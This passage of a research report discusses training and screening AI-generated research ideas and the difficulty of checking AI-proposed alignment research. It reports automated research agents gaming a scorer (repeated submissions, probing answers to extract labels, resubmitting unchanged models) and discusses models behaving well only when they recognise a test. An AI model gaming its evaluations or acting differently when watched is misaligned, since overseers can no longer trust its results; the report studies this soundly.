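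The system was right on 77% of 1,585 new pairs, while GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning was right about half the time. On a harder set of 45 pairs, the system scored 64%, compared with 49% for the majority view of five experts. The difference is seven pairs, so the size of the system's lead over experts is uncertain.

Wen and colleagues guarded against leakage, where a model already has access to the answer. At least one method in each test pair came from after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the search program could retrieve only older papers, and the descriptions left out results. They also checked whether the system relied on superficial features. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas hardly affected the system. Across 289 other features suggested by a language model, its accuracy averaged 81% when the winning idea had more of the feature than the losing idea and 69% when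 it had less.

The most relevant test for a hypothesis generator used 33 comparisons from the Stanford study, each between a new idea and an existing method. None of the comparisons had appeared online. The system was right on 64% of them, which is encouraging, but the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 78%, so the result doesn't rule out guessing. The 64% also needs to be compared with the score from always giving the more common answer.

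Wen and colleagues suggest using their predictor as a reward model, but they didn't train a generator on it. Doing so would bring back the problem of optimizing against a learned judge. Complexity and specialization were among the features that most affected the predictor's accuracy, and a generator can easily add both. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained much smaller models on a similar task, using results from public leaderboards.

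In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could recognize real findings. Each question pairs a published abstract with a copy whose results have been changed, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases". The version to which a model assigned the higher probability counted as its choice. The models outperformed human experts and were more often right when they were more confident. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* reports that the models had a smaller but still clear lead over 171 experts on a set of 100 questions altered by GPT-4.

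Choosing between two versions of a finished abstract is easier than predicting whether a new idea will work. Wen and colleagues point out that even a small fine-tuned model scores over 80% on the abstract task. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backward also do well on it. They may have learned which findings tend to go together, or learned to detect traces of the editing. If this measure were used as a reward, it would favor results that sound familiar, so a generator could raise its score by predicting what everyone expects.

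Predictions of social experiments have been more directly useful. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 preregistered survey experiments, then compared the simulated answers between conditions. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. Accuracy remained high for unpublished studies, which is good evidence against leakage. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested predictions of one large study of emotions and gender. The correlation with the actual results was 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. It was only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, so one model's success is little evidence that another will succeed.

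A laboratory could use such a predictor to choose which of several messages to test on real people. Training a generator on its predictions would be riskier, because the generator might learn to produce messages that persuade simulated people but not real ones.

### Delay, rare successes and shared credit

Citations and later papers are easy to collect but old. A generator trained on papers from 2010 to 2024 learns what researchers valued then, and it may take years to find out whether a new idea would earn the same response. Experiments give more current results but require more resources. For the reinforcement learning on their first problem, Si and colleagues needed 1,024 graphics processors at a time, eight for each of the 128 ideas in a round.

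Learning is also slow when successes are rare. Suppose an idea scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and only 1% work. If the generator writes eight ideas for each question, all eight will fail about 92% of the time, and it will learn nothing. A graded measure, such as accuracy or yield, helps because it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. But it can also favor many small improvements over one idea that might have led to something larger.

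The result also depends on who implements the idea. For the second problem, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran when Sonnet implemented them, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 did. A reward based on these runs would treat many of the same ideas as successes with one implementer and failures with the other. One solution is to have several programs or people implement each idea, but this multiplies the work.

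Ideas that build on one another create a similar problem. One of Sonnet's proposals combined adjusting the difficulty of the math problems during training with settings that had already worked. It reached 64%, but much of the gain may have come from those settings. Running them without the new idea would show how much.

### Results exist only for ideas that someone tested

Researchers choose which ideas to test, and their reasons often don't appear in the records. This can mislead a reward model even if every recorded result is correct.

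Suppose chemists have 1,000 ideas that use a popular catalyst and 1,000 that use an obscure one, and that 10% of each kind would work. They test every idea that uses the popular catalyst because the materials are at hand. They test an idea that uses the obscure catalyst only if a pilot experiment gives encouraging results, as it does for 80% of the ideas that would work and 10% of those that wouldn't.

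| Catalyst | Ideas | Would work | Tested | Worked when tested | Success rate in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Obscure | 1,000 | 100 | 170 | 80 | 47% |

The records include the catalyst but not the pilots. A reward model trained on these records will learn that ideas with the obscure catalyst succeed nearly five times as often, and a generator trained on that reward will propose more such ideas. Nobody has run pilots for these new ideas, so only 10% will work.

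The bias could also go in the opposite direction. If the chemists had demanded pilots only for ideas with the popular catalyst, the generator would have learned to prefer that catalyst.

Testing a random sample of the 830 ideas the chemists skipped would correct the estimate, as it would for ideas a judge rejects. Recording the pilots would also help, because the reward model could then learn that the pilots accounted for the difference.

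Publication also filters the data, because Wen and colleagues' pairs come from published papers and researchers seldom publish a new method that performs worse than the old ones. The pairs therefore include few of the failures that a generator most needs to avoid. This could explain the predictor's lower accuracy on the unpublished ideas, though the sample is small and those ideas may have been harder to predict for other reasons.

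Si and colleagues largely avoid this bias by trying to run every idea the generator proposes. However, an idea their software can't implement scores zero, just like one that breaks the program because it makes no sense. They report that the software failed to implement some promising ideas, so the scoring discouraged these too.

### Where results are cheap enough

Training on results is easiest in mathematics and programming. As Bisht and colleagues point out, a proof assistant can check a proof within seconds and show where it fails. Small machine-learning experiments take minutes or hours, but looking up a result in a precomputed table, such as the ones Yang and Shi used to develop their selection step, takes almost no time. Rewards based on such quick results are best suited to questions where the quick result is the one researchers want, or where they have checked that it carries over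 to larger experiments.

Parts of social science have enough old results to train good predictors. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in 210 experiments for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Finetuning LLMs on these responses improved their predictions for studies that were not in the training data. New surveys are also cheap enough that researchers can regularly check the predictions against real people's responses.

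Training on results is harder in materials science. Simulating a new material's electrons can take hours and gives only an approximate measure of its stability, while making the material can take months. Bisht and colleagues recommend using scientific simulations to train AI scientists. This would give a generator far more feedback than a laboratory could, but it would also reward materials that score well only because of errors in the simulation. A laboratory would still have to make some of the materials to detect these cases.

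A drug's long-term effects on patients take too long to measure for thousands of training steps, even with a large budget. Developers can train on earlier measurements, such as whether the drug reaches its target or shrinks tumors in mice, but these are proxies too. Training is harder still when researchers disagree about what result would show that an idea worked, because they have to agree on that before an experiment can provide a reward.

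## Why AI-proposed alignment research is hard to check

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Language models can propose ideas for it as easily as they propose drugs. Some of these ideas have a measurable target, such as how often a model lies under pressure. Others can be tested only on systems more capable than today's, or depend on a conceptual argument that no current experiment can settle. Researchers may have to judge those ideas almost entirely by how promising they seem.

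### Two proposals over time

Suppose a generator makes two proposals. One is a training method to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to abandon a correct answer when the user disagrees. The other is an argument that a model trained to be honest on questions people can check will stay honest on questions they can't, even once it is far more capable than people are.

| When | Evidence on the sycophancy method | Evidence on the honesty argument |
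|---|---|---|
| After a week | Scores on several sycophancy tests, including some the developers didn't use for tuning | The argument itself, and a trial in which a weaker model stands in for the human checkers |
| After a year | Results from other laboratories, on larger models and after further training | More such trials, and objections from other researchers |
| At deployment | Conversations in which users state false beliefs | Answers that nobody can check |

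The sycophancy scores are still a proxy, because a model could learn to resist only the kinds of pressure that the tests use. But developers would probably notice this in ordinary conversations and could correct it. Every trial of the honesty argument needs questions whose answers someone knows, so no trial tests the claim directly. After deployment, a dishonest answer might look just like an honest one until it caused damage.

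In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge, and they think alignment research has many of these. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one.

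Someone also has to combine the results of studies that may share a mistake. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of being safe, a safe system would pass every study, and an unsafe one would pass each study half the time. If the system passes ten independent studies, the probability that it is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten share a mistaken assumption that would let any system pass, the probability falls only to about 9%.

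### Is checking easier than producing?

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed building an AI system to produce most alignment research while people concentrated on evaluating that research. He argued that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. People can compare phones they could never build, and solutions to many mathematical problems are easier to check than to find.

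He thinks this holds for research too. He estimates that writing a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes at least 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes about 12 in total. Yet when two of the conference's committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time.

Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because the committees rejected most papers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. Combined with the agreement rate, this implies that each committee accepted about 23% of papers. Two committees that each accepted 23% at random would agree 65% of the time. The actual rate was higher, so the reviews weren't purely random, but agreement between reviewers doesn't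 show that the accepted papers were right.

Leike himself gives counterexamples to the claim that work is easier to check than to produce. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't check what is in them without laboratory equipment, and low-quality products flood the market. He also asks whether code is still easier to check than to write if the reviewer can't run it. But he argues that if alignment research were no easier to check than to produce, human researchers would have the same problem, because someone who found a solution couldn't convince anyone else that it worked.

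In a discussion of Leike's related essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the researcher John Wentworth objected that selecting strategies that look good to a reviewer also selects strategies that fool the reviewer. In his view, checking is easy in mathematics and physics because researchers there have precise formulations of what they study, which alignment researchers still lack. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, Wentworth (2023) compares delegating alignment with hiring an expert in a subject the client doesn't understand. The client may ask for the wrong thing or accept work that only looks right.

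Clients hire experts successfully all the time, often because they can see whether the result works. Someone who knows nothing about plumbing can tell whether a tap still leaks. The sycophancy method offers a similar test, but the honesty argument doesn't.

Another objection in the same discussion was that far more proposals look good than are good. One commenter imagined $2^{200}$ possible proposals that would persuade a reviewer, of which only $2^{100}$ would work. The reply was that the same is true of human authors, who still produce some good work. Counting possible proposals doesn't show which ones a generator will write. In Yang and Shi's experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet's claims were true far more often than claims picked at random would have been.

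In his reply, Leike thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal, even if they also rejected many good ones. He was more optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance could evaluate proposals better than they could produce them. He and Wentworth therefore agree that unaided reviewers will eventually be easy to fool, but disagree about how much AI assistance will help. Even if Leike is right, checking might not be easy enough. If a proposal takes a year to write and its flaw takes a month to find, a reviewer who has a day will still miss the flaw.

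In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats failures of evaluation as a problem even when the AI systems aren't working against people. In a talk at Anthropic, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he argued that empirical alignment research is easier to evaluate than conceptual research, and that automating the empirical part could then help people automate the rest. He takes some comfort in other sciences' ability to evaluate their research, but thinks parts of alignment may be unusually hard.

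A commenter on Carlsmith's essay pointed out that developers can judge work on making AI more capable by objective measures such as revenue, and can try again after a failure. Evaluating alignment work depends more on human judgment, and some failures may be permanent. Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, is more hopeful about trying again. He argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) that developers can improve their safeguards gradually as models improve. This should work for mistakes that show up in ordinary use, like sycophancy, but it offers less protection against a mistake that has no visible effect until a system is powerful enough to do serious harm.

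### Persuasive mistakes without a hidden aim

Training a generator on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose 20 of its 100 proposals have obvious flaws and another 20 have subtle ones. Reviewers catch 18 of the obvious flaws and 2 of the subtle ones. If training then eliminates only the obvious flaws, reviewers catch 2 flawed proposals instead of 20, so the generator seems far more reliable. But they still miss 18 flawed proposals, almost as many as the 20 they missed before.

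Training can also make this worse by teaching a model to convince people, as in the earlier experiments on human feedback, but a generator can produce convincing mistakes without such training. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some errors that people wouldn't make and so wouldn't look for. In their example, a system names a file *scheming_test.py*, which reveals to the model under test that it is being checked for hidden plans. The experiment might look sound and give a reassuring result, even though the model behaved well only because it recognized the test.

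An AI system could also mislead its reviewers deliberately, which would make all of these problems harder to solve.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Automated researchers have done well when a program could score their work. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The weak model represents people supervising a system more capable than they are. The score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

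$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{strong model's accuracy with correct labels} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}.$$

If the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would reach 80% after training on correct labels, then a strong model that reaches 75% after training on the weak model's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 within five days for about $18,000. These scores came from held-out data, some of it from different sources than the training data.

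The held-out data gave less protection than usual, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the one that happened to score best. Some also changed their answer to a single question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. On math problems, an agent noticed that the most common answer was often correct, and on programming problems, agents ran the code instead of learning from the weak model's labels. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks.

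Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on math and programming data that the agents hadn't used to develop them. One worked on both, and the other only on math. They also tried an idea with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own training system, where it improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they drew too weak a signal from the larger model, since they tried only one simple way of asking for its preferences. The ideas weren't specific to one dataset, but the PGR of 0.97 doesn't indicate how well they would work elsewhere.

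*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested a wider range of problems. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten failures in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and leaking private information. Each team spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and improving its scores on three to five benchmarks. A method that made no progress on any one benchmark scored zero overall, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

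The agents reduced all ten failures. In every case, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In automated audits, where another model holds a conversation designed to provoke bad behavior, the selected methods helped with almost every failure. A monitor found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance.

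Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but Chen and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly. Each person had up to eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so the optimizer's curse inflates it.

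Two further runs accepted only methods that a language-model judge rated as novel enough. The winning methods scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from ordinary runs. But in the audits, the novel method did much better at reducing power-seeking and worse at reducing sycophancy. These are single cases, but the judge's novelty rating didn't reliably predict whether a method would generalize.

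### Agents with an open question

Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions that had no score to improve. Claude Opus 4.8 spent six days on the central question of each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with $3,000 for its own use and additional computing power for experiments. One question, how to describe and control a language model's personas, is close to alignment. The other was how to detect changes in the data given to a tabular model.

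The agents did nearly all the engineering, and the original authors found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak experiments and settled for narrower claims. In the tables project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal would. The original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A repeat of the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

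Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Chen and colleagues got much better results with the same model, so a lack of basic technical skill probably doesn't explain the failure. The two results were also judged by different standards, since a method can beat an untrained model without being worth a paper at a leading conference.

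The agents had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviewers' findings give some support to Leike's view that checking research is easier than producing it, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

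These papers also weren't the kind of work Bowkis and colleagues fear most, because the experts weren't persuaded. If a better model's papers pass the same review, the research may have improved, or its flaws may have become harder to see.

### From scored problems to unscored ones

The scored studies are good evidence that AI systems can search for training methods and run the experiments, at least when someone else has decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues chose several benchmarks for each of the ten failures, which measured it in different ways. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize. Nobody has a comparable set of benchmarks for the honesty argument, and an agent good at raising a score may be no better at recognizing that the score measures the wrong thing.

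Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would help people train AI systems on problems that nobody can score. But they could calculate PGR only because they had the correct answers. People supervising a system that knows more than they do won't have correct answers to compare against, so they couldn't tell a PGR of 0.97 from one of 0.23. They would have to judge whether a method that worked on small models would still work on that system.

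Bowkis and colleagues see the same difficulty in training agents on questions with known answers and hoping the skill carries over. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a new one. Its predictions are easy to score, but checking whether the new test detects dishonesty requires another way to tell when a model is dishonest.

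## Screening alignment proposals before their results are known

Few laboratories have the resources to carry out every alignment proposal a generator writes, and for some proposals, such as the honesty argument, a decisive result may never arrive. Researchers therefore need ways to screen proposals before their results are known. Every screening method is fallible, and combining several helps less when their errors overlap.

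### When a second screen adds nothing

Suppose 5% of a generator's alignment proposals are sound, and a screen passes 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. The table follows 1,000 proposals through that screen and then through different kinds of second screen. All the rates are invented.

| Screening | Sound proposals left | Unsound proposals left | Share sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 950 | 5% |
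| One screen | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Plus a second that repeats the first one's verdicts | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| Plus a second that copies half the verdicts and judges the rest afresh | 36 | 114 | 24% |
| Plus a weaker independent screen (passes 60% of sound, 30% of unsound) | 24 | 57 | 30% |
| Plus an equally good independent screen | 32 | 38 | 46% |

Two screens are independent here if an unsound proposal that passes one is no more likely to pass the other, and the same is true of sound proposals. Ten more reviews that repeat the first screen's verdicts would remove none of the 190 unsound proposals that passed it, while one independent review of the same quality would remove 152. Even a much weaker screen is more useful than a copy if it is independent of the first. But each independent screen also discards some sound proposals, and two good screens together lose 18 of the original 50.

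Reviewers are likely to repeat one another's mistakes if they are copies of one model, or if they have all read the same persuasive summary.

### One proposal, broken into claims

Suppose a generator produces a proposal to make models honest by rewarding them for giving consistent answers to differently worded versions of the same question. The stated rationale is that lies are harder to keep consistent than the truth, so a model trained this way will stay honest even on questions nobody can check.

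A screener can start by splitting the proposal into claims, estimating how likely each one is to be true if the earlier ones are, and looking for a test. The estimates below are invented too.

| Claim | Probability | Test available now |
|---|---|---|
| Models contradict themselves more when they lie than when they tell the truth | 50% | A few days of questions with known answers |
| Rewarding consistency makes models lie less, instead of lying more consistently | 50% | A few weeks of training small models |
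| The effect survives in large models and after further training | 50% | Several months of larger experiments |
| It holds in far more capable models, on questions people can't check | 40% | None |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 5%. Confirming the first claim would raise the proposal's probability to 10%, and confirming the first three would raise it to 40%, the highest it can reach with current tests. The list also shows that a few days' work could end the project.

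The method fails if the list omits an important assumption, such as this proposal's assumption that the model has a settled view of what is true. Related errors are another difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues count breaking a task into easier parts among the leading ideas for supervising work that people are bad at judging, but say that nobody has a good way to recombine the parts when their errors are related. For example, someone who tests the first three claims on the same set of questions might make the same mistake in all three tests.

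### Models with a known flaw

To test the second claim, researchers could train a small model to lie about chemistry and leave a copy of it honest. They would then apply the consistency training to both and check whether the lies disappeared. If the proposal were for a lie detector, a screener who didn't know which model was which would use the detector to try to identify the one trained to lie. In both cases the researchers would know the right answer because they trained the model to lie themselves.

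*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that proposes and tests explanations of how AI models work. To test one of its hypotheses, the system trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe advice about chemistry laboratories, then kept only the teacher's answers that another model judged safe. A second model trained on these answers still gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of test questions, compared with 20.3% without that training and 18.3% after training on answers from an ordinary teacher. A reviewer who had read only the training data would probably have approved the data.

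A detector can miss a flaw that it shares with the model it examines. MINT's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarizes work by Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. The researchers built oracles from two models, one fixated on Italian food and the other on military submarines. Each oracle detected the other fixation but tended to miss its own. A laboratory that used one model to build both the detector and the test cases could therefore get a misleading result.

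A planted lie may also be easier to find than one that arises during ordinary training. A model trained for an afternoon to lie about chemistry might often contradict itself, while a lie that survived months of training might be perfectly consistent.

### Planted errors

Researchers can test reviewers in a similar way, by adding errors to sound papers and counting how many the reviewers find. *FLAWS* (2025) uses a language model to extract one of a paper's main claims and then insert an error that undermines it. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers on 100 errors in ten papers. It cites a similar study by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago, in which the best setup found 71.6% of the errors.

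The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, which *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* doesn't report. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) is designed to measure both. Reviewers receive one clean copy of each paper and three copies with up to four errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. Objections to the clean copy count as false alarms unless they identify real errors.

The mix of errors in a test also matters. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of numerical errors and 30% of reasoning errors. If a test contains equal numbers of each, they will catch 60% of the errors. But if four-fifths of the errors in real proposals are reasoning errors, they will catch only 42%. The rate could be even lower for a generator trained on reviewers' approval, because it would make fewer of the errors that reviewers notice.

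A laboratory could prepare a version of the consistency proposal in which the training and test questions overlap, so that a model could do well by memorizing answers. If only three of ten reviewers noticed the overlap, approval of the original by all ten would be weak evidence that it was free of this kind of mistake.

### Predicting withheld results

A laboratory can also screen proposals with models that predict experimental results, after testing those models on finished experiments whose results are withheld. To guard against leakage, the prompt in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) includes an instruction not to infer results from the order or labels of the experiments.

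In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had five current models predict how 269 ideas would change the scores of programs for eight machine-learning competitions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions had a 0.7 correlation with the results. Under the normal model used earlier in this report, picking the idea it rated highest would on average capture about 70% of the gain from picking the best one. The models also showed no sign of bias toward their own ideas, which is encouraging for cases where the same model generates and judges ideas.

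The task was probably easier than screening, because half the ideas came from prompts asking for a change that would make the program worse. Accuracy also varied widely between competitions, with GPT-6 Astra's predictions explaining 81% of the variation in one and 2% in another.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate large changes. The models did underestimate the largest changes that occurred, but so will any forecaster who is sensibly uncertain. A laboratory choosing ideas needs to know how much gain to expect from a given prediction. The reported figures imply that each additional point of predicted gain came with about 0.8 points of real gain for Opus 5.5 and 0.6 for the weakest model, Kimi K3. The ideas with the highest predictions will therefore still tend to gain less than predicted.

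*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which draws on more than 2,600 experimental records, found that giving models knowledge gained from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predictions and results by 0.27. This could help more than switching to a different model.

None of these experiments was about alignment. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten alignment failures, suggest research-outcome forecasters as future work. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* proposed a test from a neighboring field. It would use a model whose training ended just after the release of DiffPure, a defense against manipulated inputs. Researchers would ask the model how to defeat DiffPure, then compare its answer with the attack that later worked.

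Leakage can be hard to rule out in such tests. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research?* distrusted its results because it listed a December 2025 paper as memorized by Claude Haiku 4.5, which was released in October 2025.

A forecaster with a good record could help decide whether to test the first two claims of the consistency proposal. The fourth claim has no past results on which a forecaster could build a record.

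### Debate and assisted critique

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may know much less than they do, picks one. Researchers hope each debater will expose the other's errors. They often compare debate with a setup in which a single adviser argues for one answer, whether or not it is right. Reading a persuasive proposal is closer to the single-adviser setup.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised the share who chose correctly from 41% to 58%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51% before, 49% after). Roughly half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic,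 so debate helped correct mistaken views, although 58% is not much above the 50% expected from guessing.

Debate helped model judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance.

Going from three model judges to seven also produced no significant gain under any of the procedures. When all seven were copies of one model, outvoted judges who were right gave up their answer during discussion 17% of the time, while outvoted judges who were wrong corrected theirs only 9% of the time. With a mixture of models, these figures were 11% and 28%. Among people, combining separate votes after the debate raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, and further discussion added nothing. These results fit the two-screen arithmetic and suggest that a laboratory should vary its reviewers and collect their votes separately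 before adding more reviewers.

A full debate may not be necessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve programming or logic problems and another criticize the solution before a weaker judge ruled on it. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In those three combinations, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but a laboratory could check both conditions before relying on a critic.

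Other formats may work better than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together to find exactly where they disagreed. Model judges were then right 62% of the time, compared with 49% after a standard debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging debates about COVID-19 were right 70% of the time, and language models assigned human backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time.

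Judges should also be wary of rewarding arguments for their quality alone. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models persuaded judges more often when they defended their stated beliefs, but their arguments against those beliefs were rated higher in quality, particularly clarity and relevance.

A useful critic of the consistency proposal would point out that a model could earn the reward by telling the same lie every time. A judge can check that objection by running the second test. The judge has no similar test for an argument about far more capable models, and most of the evidence that debate works comes from questions with known answers.

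### Reviewers who see only the claims

A laboratory could give one reviewer the full proposal and another only a table of its claims and tests. The second reviewer couldn't be swayed by the rest of the proposal, so the two reviewers' errors should overlap less. However, the person or model who prepares the table might leave out a good argument or hide a bad one.

There is little evidence that removing promotional wording before a reward model scores an idea leads to better ideas. Gu and colleagues compared generators trained with and without this step. A model judge preferred ideas from the generator trained with it in 45 of 76 pairs, which could easily be luck. The researchers didn't check whether the rewriting preserved the ideas' content, and nobody carried out the ideas.

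Experts disagree about alignment proposals even when they read the full text. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten safety researchers to score 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time. Among preferences that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, the match rate was 68%.

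Much of that gain came from keeping only the confident judgments, which made up less than a fifth of the total. Across all judgments, agreement after discussion was 49%. Discussion may remove misreadings, but it can also lead two people to share an error, so a laboratory should record their separate scores before they talk.

Baig and colleagues then tested 19 models on 92 pairs of proposals with a clear favorite. They estimate that researchers agree on such pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, which is about what the best of 19 models would score if all were guessing independently. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, which suggests some skill, but most models' scores were indistinguishable from chance.

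The researchers' preferences aren't ground truth either. They had about six minutes per proposal before discussion, and a commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) avoid treating human choices as correct. They ask models to choose between the next step a paper's authors recommended and one from a similar paper, then report how often each model agrees with the authors and how stable its choices are. For conceptual claims like the fourth one, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) offers benchmarks that test argument on questions without practical feedback.

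### Paying for one stage at a time

A funder can pay for a project one test at a time instead of accepting or rejecting the whole project. Suppose testing the first three claims of the consistency proposal would cost \$2,000, \$20,000 and \$200,000. Committing to all three tests at the start costs \$222,000. Paying for each test only if the previous one succeeds costs \$62,000 on average, because half of such projects fail the first test and half of the rest fail the second.

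The funder should write down the stopping conditions before seeing any results, as with the predicted effect size for compound K. For the first claim, the funder might decide to stop unless lies lead to contradictions at least 10 percentage points more often than true answers do, on questions the developers haven't used.

Some AI research systems already work in stages. Wang and colleagues' system runs a small sanity check before each full experiment, tests whether positive results hold up with other methods or data, and has a model from another company review the work. It stops when the results are reliable or when it reaches its revision limit.

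Wen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that, early in developing their weak-to-strong agents, choosing specific ideas in advance worked much worse than giving the agents broad directions and letting them experiment. Many of the ideas Claude generated beforehand sounded principled but didn't work. Agents without a fixed workflow first ran tests that needed little compute, and committed to full training only if the premise held. The researchers didn't confirm these observations at full scale, but the failed ideas are direct examples of alignment proposals that seemed more promising than they were.

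Giving each agent a different starting direction also helped, because agents without one soon converged on a few similar ideas. In the later experiments by Chen and colleagues, directions from people didn't lead to better scores. Both teams used a score to decide which ideas to keep. Funders seem to have published little about how they choose among AI-proposed alignment projects without such a score.

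Early stopping can end good projects. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning methods mostly failed on small models, but thought they might work on more capable ones. They also warn that a search guided only by scores may abandon a whole direction because of a bad setting that an agent could have found in the training logs. A stopping rule could therefore allow one repair when there is evidence that the implementation failed. Funders can also discount a generator's claims based on its track record and test a few randomly chosen rejected proposals.

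### How much to automate

The argument for accepting weak screening is that waiting for a better screen is also risky. Baig and colleagues argue that automating safety research may become necessary if automated AI development outpaces people's ability to reduce the risks. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. In the invented example, one mediocre screen reduces the number of tests per sound proposal from 20 to about six. If a test takes a few days and some computing power, a laboratory would lose more by spending a year on a better screen than by testing some bad ideas.

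Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to make overly optimistic safety assessments more likely. Developers may not discover that an assessment was wrong until they have deployed a dangerous system.

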